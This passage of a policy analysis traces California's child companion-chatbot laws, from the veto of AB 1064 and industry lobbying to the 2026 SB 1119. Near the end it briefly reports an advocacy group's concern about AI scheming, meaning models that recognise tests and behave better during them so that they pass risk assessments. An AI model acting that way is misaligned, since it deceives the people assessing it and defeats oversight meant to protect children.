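The coalition warned that lawyers would interpret the bill too broadly in private lawsuits. In April it had given the example that, because the bill did not define harm, one parent might sue because a chatbot introduced a child to Ayn Rand and another might sue over Karl Marx. The closed list of six behaviors removed that risk, and a family would have needed to prove actual harm from a violation. The clause on flattery was still open to argument, and CCIA's Aodhan Downey told Lima-Strong that such "subjective" standards could bring a wave of lawsuits.

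### The $40 billion estimate

The coalition put the worst-case cost of AB 1064 at $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in lost state tax revenue by the end of the decade. It took forecasts that AI will raise economic output by between 1% and 15%, assumed that tax revenue would rise in proportion, and applied the percentages to California's 2024 revenue of about $266 billion:

- 1% × $266 billion ≈ $2.7 billion
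- 15% × $266 billion ≈ $40 billion

These sums are the entire increase in tax revenue that AI might bring. AB 1064 could have cost that much only by cancelling nearly all of AI's benefit to the state, and the coalition itself describes the scenario as one in which California effectively bans most practical uses of AI. The bill covered only minors' companion chatbots. If these accounted for 1% of AI's economic contribution and the bill eliminated them entirely, the loss would be $27 million to $400 million a year. Even 1% is probably too high, since most of the forecast gain would come from adults' work.

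In the coalition's milder scenario, companies move 2,000 jobs out of California. At $200,000 a job and an effective state income tax rate of 7.25%, the state would lose $29 million a year. Lost tax on employees' shares could add as much as $15 million, for a total of $44 million. The coalition called this total a "floor" even though the $15 million is a maximum. If 20,000 jobs moved, the total would be $440 million.

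The coalition gave no evidence that any jobs would leave California, and moving them would not have changed a company's duties under the bill. The estimate also assumes that other employers would not hire the workers or fill the gap, and it leaves out any savings from preventing harm to children.

The same figures are in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee on August 18. The coalition did not lower its estimate after the September 5 amendments limited the bill to companion chatbots.

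### Lobbying and advertising

Ads against AB 1064 focused on schools. Lima-Strong found that TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen digital ads opposing the bill, including one warning that teachers "won't be equipped to prepare students for the future". The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. Over two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills.

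Much larger sums went on lobbying, but it is unclear how much of that money concerned this bill. Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that supported AB 1064, calculated that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in the first six months of the session. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) describes this as spending against a series of AI bills. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, gives the same total for technology companies' lobbying in Sacramento, including on data centers' energy use. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" but gave no figure for AB 1064 alone.

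State filings for individual organizations have the same limitation. In the first half of 2025, Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The industry groups' total was about five times as large, not counting companies' own lobbying. Meta alone spent $219,800, according to Wolffe's *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*. OpenAI spent more than $155,000 over the whole year, according to Route Fifty (2026).

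These half-year totals also stop in June, before the busiest months. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that no organization had hired new lobbyists "at the last minute" to fight her before. In September, while Newsom was considering the bill, Meta launched a political committee to support state candidates who favor AI development. A Meta spokesperson would not say whether the company opposed any particular bill on Newsom's desk.

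### The advocates and their break with SB 243

The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents but included many more organizations. The California Senate Rules Committee listed seven supporters on August 29 and 23 on September 8. By September 22, nearly 70 organizations, including the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the California Catholic Conference, were urging Newsom to sign, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta also supported the bill.

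The campaign relied heavily on the deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and a third teenager, Juliana Peralta of Colorado. Parents who had lost children joined the appeal, and other parents whose children's deaths involved chatbots testified in the US Senate that September. At a news conference in Sacramento, Aleeza Siddique, a high school student, described friends who were addicted to Character.AI and talked about chatbots as if they were people. Another speaker, Soraya Johnson, described classmates making deepfake videos of her, a serious harm that AB 1064 did not address. The governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had called regulation "essential" at an event that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California hosted in August.

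Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California pediatricians also backed SB 243 at first. They withdrew their support days before the final vote, after amendments removed independent audits, delayed some requirements, and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians feared that the weakened bill would "mislead parents" into thinking their children were protected.

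The industry was divided too. CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to favor SB 243 over AB 1064, while TechNet still had concerns about SB 243 and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both. The legislators behind the two bills supported each other's measures and wanted both signed. SB 243 gave Newsom a way to act on chatbots without signing AB 1064, and two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that his office had consulted on its latest amendments.

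### The veto message

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, hours after signing SB 243. He supported the bill's goal and called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but objected that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He wrote that adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely and judge its output for bias and misinformation, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping the tools from them.

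The argument depends on companies withdrawing general-purpose chatbots. A teenager can learn to spot a chatbot's errors by using one that doesn't ask about her feelings, and the bill did not restrict such chatbots. Newsom did not discuss whether companies could remove the emotional features and keep their young users. He also did not identify which part of the bill made it too broad, though he mentioned the "not foreseeably capable" standard in his opening sentence.

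Governor Newsom's veto message left out most of the arguments that industry groups had given him, as the table shows. The coalition's column combines the arguments in its September letter with those that legislative staff quoted.

| Argument | NetChoice | CCIA-led coalition | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors would lose access to useful chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young people need to learn how to use AI | No | Yes | Yes |
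| Lawmakers should try again the next year | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bill violates the First Amendment | Yes | Yes | No |
| The factual-accuracy clause is unworkable | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bill would harm the state's economy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private lawsuits would multiply | No | Yes | No |
| Age checks endanger privacy | Only against AB 1043 | Yes | No |
| Children would turn to adult products | Yes | No | No |

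Newsom's veto message used one argument that NetChoice had made, but the coalition had made it first. In April the coalition warned that the bill was "tantamount to barring minor users" from AI services. In July CCIA (2025) stated that the bill "effectively bans" any AI system that minors might reach. Newsom later wrote of finding an approach that did not "effectively ban" the technology. Lima-Strong saw similarities between the message and the arguments of TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress, but did not mention NetChoice.

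Newsom's other decisions also suggest that NetChoice's constitutional case did not persuade him. He vetoed three of the five bills in Lilly's letter but signed AB 56 and AB 1043, both of which Lilly had called unconstitutional. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) noted that Newsom also signed SB 53 on the day NetChoice sent the letter. SB 53 was a narrower successor to SB 1047, the vetoed bill that Lilly had cited as a precedent.

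Newsom may have counted the prospect of a NetChoice lawsuit against AB 1064 without saying so in his veto message, and his staff may have read Lilly's letter closely. But his office was already working on SB 243 before NetChoice wrote, and the coalition had supplied every objection he used. On the available evidence, NetChoice played at most a supporting role in the veto and may have had no effect.

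### Reactions

NetChoice applauded the three vetoes but claimed no credit for them. Lilly said NetChoice hoped to work with Newsom on "meaningful and lawful provisions", but spent most of the statement predicting that the two bills he had signed would fail in court.

TechNet thanked the governor and said AB 1064 had threatened learning tools, crisis response and "potentially life-saving medical treatments". Other industry representatives had cited programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. The bill would have covered few of these, since a screening or diagnostic program does not normally simulate a relationship with a child, though it might more plausibly have covered crisis chatbots.

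Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with "Big Tech" over bereaved families. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, blamed industry pressure for the veto and, Newsday reported, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger." OpenAI praised Newsom for signing SB 243.

Danny Weiss, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, was more measured about the governor, acknowledging in StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* that Newsom had many technology bills to evaluate. He objected that AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering children chatbots that promote self-harm, and that SB 243 does not. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing such content, but a company that has one can keep offering its chatbot to children.

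## After the veto: the ballot measures and the 2026 law

On October 22, 2025, nine days after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative rather than wait for the bill Newsom had promised. With enough petition signatures, the measure would have gone directly to California voters. It would have kept minors off chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit conversation, much as AB 1064 would have. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, it would also have banned smartphones during the school day, set damages for harm from chatbots or social media, and stopped companies from selling or sharing minors' data without consent.

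OpenAI filed a rival initiative on December 5. It would have required chatbots to tell users under 18 that they were talking to an AI, and developers to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and report that protocol to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. SB 243 already imposed all of these duties. But each initiative provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, as CalMatters reported, so OpenAI's measure could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both. Critics called the filing manipulative.

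On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it would require:

- age assurance, with protective settings for users under 18;
- safeguards against content promoting self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexually explicit acts;
- measures to prevent emotional dependence and simulated romance;
- parental controls, and alerts to parents if a child showed signs of self-harm;
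- annual risk assessments, and independent audits reported to the attorney general.

Common Sense Media gave up the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using sexually capable chatbots. In return it gained OpenAI's support for audits and risk assessments, which OpenAI's own initiative had lacked. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the company's interest by saying that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that OpenAI needed their trust to keep its "societal license" to operate.

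### Why other child-safety groups objected

Two groups that had sponsored AI laws in California, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter against the merged measure. They objected that defining the harms to children as "severe harms" would leave out much emotional distress, and that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in state law. CITED's director, John Bennett, complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone. He would have expected the group to propose something very strong and use it as leverage in the legislature.

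Enforcement was another weakness. The January announcement mentions investigations and penalties by the attorney general but no lawsuits by families, which AB 1064 would have allowed. Children Now, an advocacy group, later wrote that the initiative had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. Common Sense Media did not answer the letter's specific points but replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI safety for young people, whether voters or legislators passed it.

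Critics also feared that the legislature would struggle to amend the measure later. The difficulty would have depended on whether the measure changed an ordinary statute or the state constitution, and reports differ on this. CalMatters and KQED described a constitutional amendment, and Senator Padilla objected to it on that ground. CalMatters reported that it needed 874,641 signatures. Ballotpedia described a statute needing 546,651 signatures, and LAist gave the same figure.

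Both numbers are real California thresholds. A constitutional amendment needs signatures equal to 8% of the votes in the last governor's election, and a statute needs 5%. The measure was probably a statute, at least in the version its backers meant to circulate. Ballotpedia reports that the legislature could have amended it by a two-thirds vote with the governor's signature, as long as the changes were consistent with the measure, whereas legislators cannot change California's constitution without voter approval. Two-thirds is still a higher bar than the simple majority that most bills need, so Bennett's concern holds either way.

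Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put the measure on hold. The exact date is unclear. Critics published an open letter against the measure on March 18. By April 14, business groups were writing about the ballot proposals in the past tense, and legislators had their own bills.

### Two bills become one

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. Both bills built on the framework of the abandoned initiative, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

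AB 2023 passed the Assembly in May and cleared a Senate committee 6 to 1 on August 13. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that it went to the inactive file on August 30 at Padilla's request. The two-year session was about to end, so this almost certainly finished the bill. It was not a defeat for the bill's two authors, who also authored SB 1119, which passed on August 31.

The Assembly approved SB 1119 by 64 to 4 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10 as one of 13 bills on children's online safety. Its official short name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents supported the bill.

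### What SB 1119 requires

The chaptered text of SB 1119, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces, lets children use companion chatbots if operators manage the risks. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess whether it could cause a child any of four "covered harms", and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The four are:

1. foreseeable physical or financial harm;
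2. severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child";
3. highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
4. unlawful discrimination.

The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. Several come from AB 1064, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. Others are new, such as claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and helping them hide their use of it.

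Some protections are default settings that only a parent can change. Notifications are off, each session is limited to one hour, and a child can chat for at most two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into later ones, although the text appears to allow this for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has effective safeguards. If no parent links an account to the child's, the defaults stay in place.

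When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct route to a crisis line, or both. It may not alert the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any alert. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

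The table sets the main provisions beside those of AB 1064.

| Subject | AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 1119 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No access for children if listed behaviors are foreseeable | Access, if the operator assesses risks and takes reasonable measures |
| Chatbots covered | Those with three features, including unprompted questions about emotions | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions |
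| Flattery | Validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Time limits | None | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audits | None | First due by January 1, 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
| Civil penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
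| Lawsuits by families | For actual harm, with punitive damages | For actual harm, with no mention of punitive damages |

SB 1119 counts penalties by child, which removes an ambiguity in AB 1064. If a negligent violation affects 1,000 children, the maximum penalty is $5 million. Under AB 1064, it might have been $25,000 or $25 million, depending on how a court counted violations. Families can sue under SB 1119 only over certain duties, mainly those on crises, default settings and harmful replies. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

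Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. The text has two versions of the audit section, with the same deadlines and revenue exemption. Which version applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, becomes law.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including break reminders every three hours, and sets no later date for that deletion. Read literally, the law ends those duties on January 1, 2027, six months before their replacements start. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force.

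### How the 2025 objections fared

Under SB 1119, the 15-year-old who told her homework chatbot about a quarrel with a friend can keep using it, but unless a parent turns on its memory, it can't ask her next week whether she still feels lonely. If she says she plans to skip meals and the chatbot praises her, the operator has broken the rule only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent such replies. This standard answers the industry's strongest objection to AB 1064, that no developer could show that a chatbot was incapable of giving a bad answer.

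The new law also avoids the dispute over factual accuracy. It restricts "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", and telling a seven-year-old that Santa is real is not flattery. Judging what is disproportionate will still take some discretion. The law partly addresses the complaint about treating all minors alike by setting a looser memory rule for older teenagers and letting parents block access for children under 16.

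NetChoice had warned that children would move to products built for adults. SB 1119 requires an operator to either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections, so an operator can't avoid the rules by not asking how old users are. To determine age, an operator must use the age signal from AB 1043, which Lilly had also opposed, with another state age rule as a fallback.

The industry ended up with a law that defines companion chatbots more broadly than AB 1064 would have. SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition, which, unlike AB 1064's, does not require a chatbot to ask unprompted emotional questions. The committee's staff counted ChatGPT and Gemini among the products that can qualify. A 17-year-old who uses one of them only for schoolwork may therefore face a two-hour daily limit that AB 1064 would not have imposed. TechNet raised this objection, and it is a good one, though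 a parent can lift the limit.

### The business coalition and the August amendments

The California Chamber of Commerce led the main opposition in 2026, joined by CCIA, the Civil Justice Association of California, the Insights Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. They took a position of "oppose unless amended", milder than their outright opposition to AB 1064. In the Chamber's April 14 letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the groups welcomed the bill's general approach of preserving young people's access to AI and its use of the AB 1043 signal.

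Several of their complaints were familiar from 2025. They called the standard of harm to a "reasonable child" too subjective, because children differ so much in age and resilience. They also warned that unclear rules and heavy liability might discourage companies from offering chatbots at all. For example, they feared that the rule against attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child could cover general wellness suggestions. The rule is unlikely to cover advice to get more sleep, but it is less clear whether it covers teaching breathing exercises to an anxious child.

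Audits were a newer issue. The coalition argued that companies under European audit rules had spent millions of dollars because qualified auditors were scarce, and that no auditor could assess a chatbot's effect on an individual child's emotions. The American Innovators Network objected that audits and yearly risk assessments would burden startups most.

The coalition and TechNet also asked legislators to learn from SB 243 before adding to it. The coalition wrote that SB 243 would take effect only in July 2027, but that date applies to the annual reports the law requires. TechNet correctly described the law's main duties as already in force.

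The final law meets many of these demands. The version before the committee on July 1 required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, who could share the reports with researchers. The signed law requires audits every two years, drops the rulemaking, and makes the reports confidential, allowing the attorney general to obtain them only for cause. Risk assessments are due before a release or major change instead of every year. The law also deletes SB 243's duties toward minors, which removes much of the overlap that TechNet complained about, and its revenue threshold exempts most startups from audits until 2032.

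Other changes came very late. Amendments on August 17 added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor. The next version, dated August 28, dropped that duty and the punitive damages for families, as the successive summaries on CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026) show. It kept the time limits and the "reasonable child" standard.

### Advocates who wanted more

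Common Sense Media, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported SB 1119, but some child-safety groups thought it too weak. In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed both that bill and AB 2023 unless legislators amended them. Its main demand in *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026) was a ban on chatbots that pose as a child's friend. The bills then prohibited only claims to be sentient, conscious or human, and the institute argued that a lonely child can grow attached to a chatbot that openly admits it is a machine. It imagined a chatbot telling a child that "only a law could ever make me leave you" while obeying the time limit.

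The final text partly does this. Operators must now take measures to prevent chatbots from claiming to be capable of emotion, and a chatbot that professes lasting feelings for a child is making that claim. They must also take measures to prevent claims of a special understanding of the child. But the law has no general rule against simulated friendship, so "I am your friend" may be acceptable if the chatbot says no more than that.

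The institute also objected to the word "severe", arguing that nobody would let a toy manufacturer burn children as long as the burns were not severe. CITED and Tech Oversight California had made the same criticism of the ballot measure, and the word is still in the signed law's definition of emotional harm. The word matters most for risk assessments, since the 14 prohibited behaviors apply whether or not the harm is severe. SB 1119 also leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, which addresses the fear that the ballot measure would shield companies.

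The institute's third objection concerned what AI researchers call scheming. Some models can recognize a test and behave better during it, so the institute wanted risk assessments to cover this explicitly. The final law does not mention it. An operator must describe its testing methods and, if it relies only on public benchmarks, explain why, but a chatbot that behaves well only when tested could still pass.

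By July the institute had moved to supporting the bill if it was amended. The institute and another group, Parent Collective, asked for elements of a chatbot bill that had recently passed in New York and built on the language of AB 1064.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED. On August 28, 2026, the day of the final amendments, the company wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI gave teenagers' continued access as its main reason, saying that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

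OpenAI was therefore consistent on access, having opposed a bill that might have kept teenagers off ChatGPT and supported one that let them stay. Its position on oversight changed much more. Its December initiative mostly repeated existing law, while SB 1119 subjects the company to audits, advertising limits and lawsuits by families. In July, its trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless it was amended.

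The law also suits OpenAI's existing products. The company wrote that ChatGPT for Teens already had parental controls, break reminders and rules against romantic roleplay and emotional dependence. It called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers and praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of it. A competitor without these features would have more to build by July 2027.

### NetChoice in 2026

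NetChoice did not sign the business coalition's April letter, and it is not among the opponents the committee listed on July 1. As of early December 2026, there was no known NetChoice statement on SB 1119 or NetChoice lawsuit against it. Its absence from both lists is weak evidence that it was indifferent to the bill, because it had also joined the opposition to AB 1064 late.

In October NetChoice challenged in court the social media health warnings required by AB 56. According to Law360, it argued that the state cannot force online services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. Foster (2026) reports in *NetChoice Sues New York* that it sued New York over a similar law on November 13. Lecher (2026) reports in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta, TikTok and Google had challenged California's new ban on addictive social media features for children the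 week before.

The AB 56 case shows that NetChoice is willing to sue over a law it failed to get vetoed, and that it may wait to do so. It filed about a year after Newsom signed the bill, shortly before the warnings were due to become mandatory. On the same timetable, a challenge to SB 1119 would come in the first half of 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* had predicted that the disclosures in both AB 56 and SB 243 might face First Amendment challenges as compelled speech. SB 1119 also requires a disclosure, a periodic reminder to children that the chatbot is an AI. That reminder would be easier to defend than a health warning because it states an undisputed fact.
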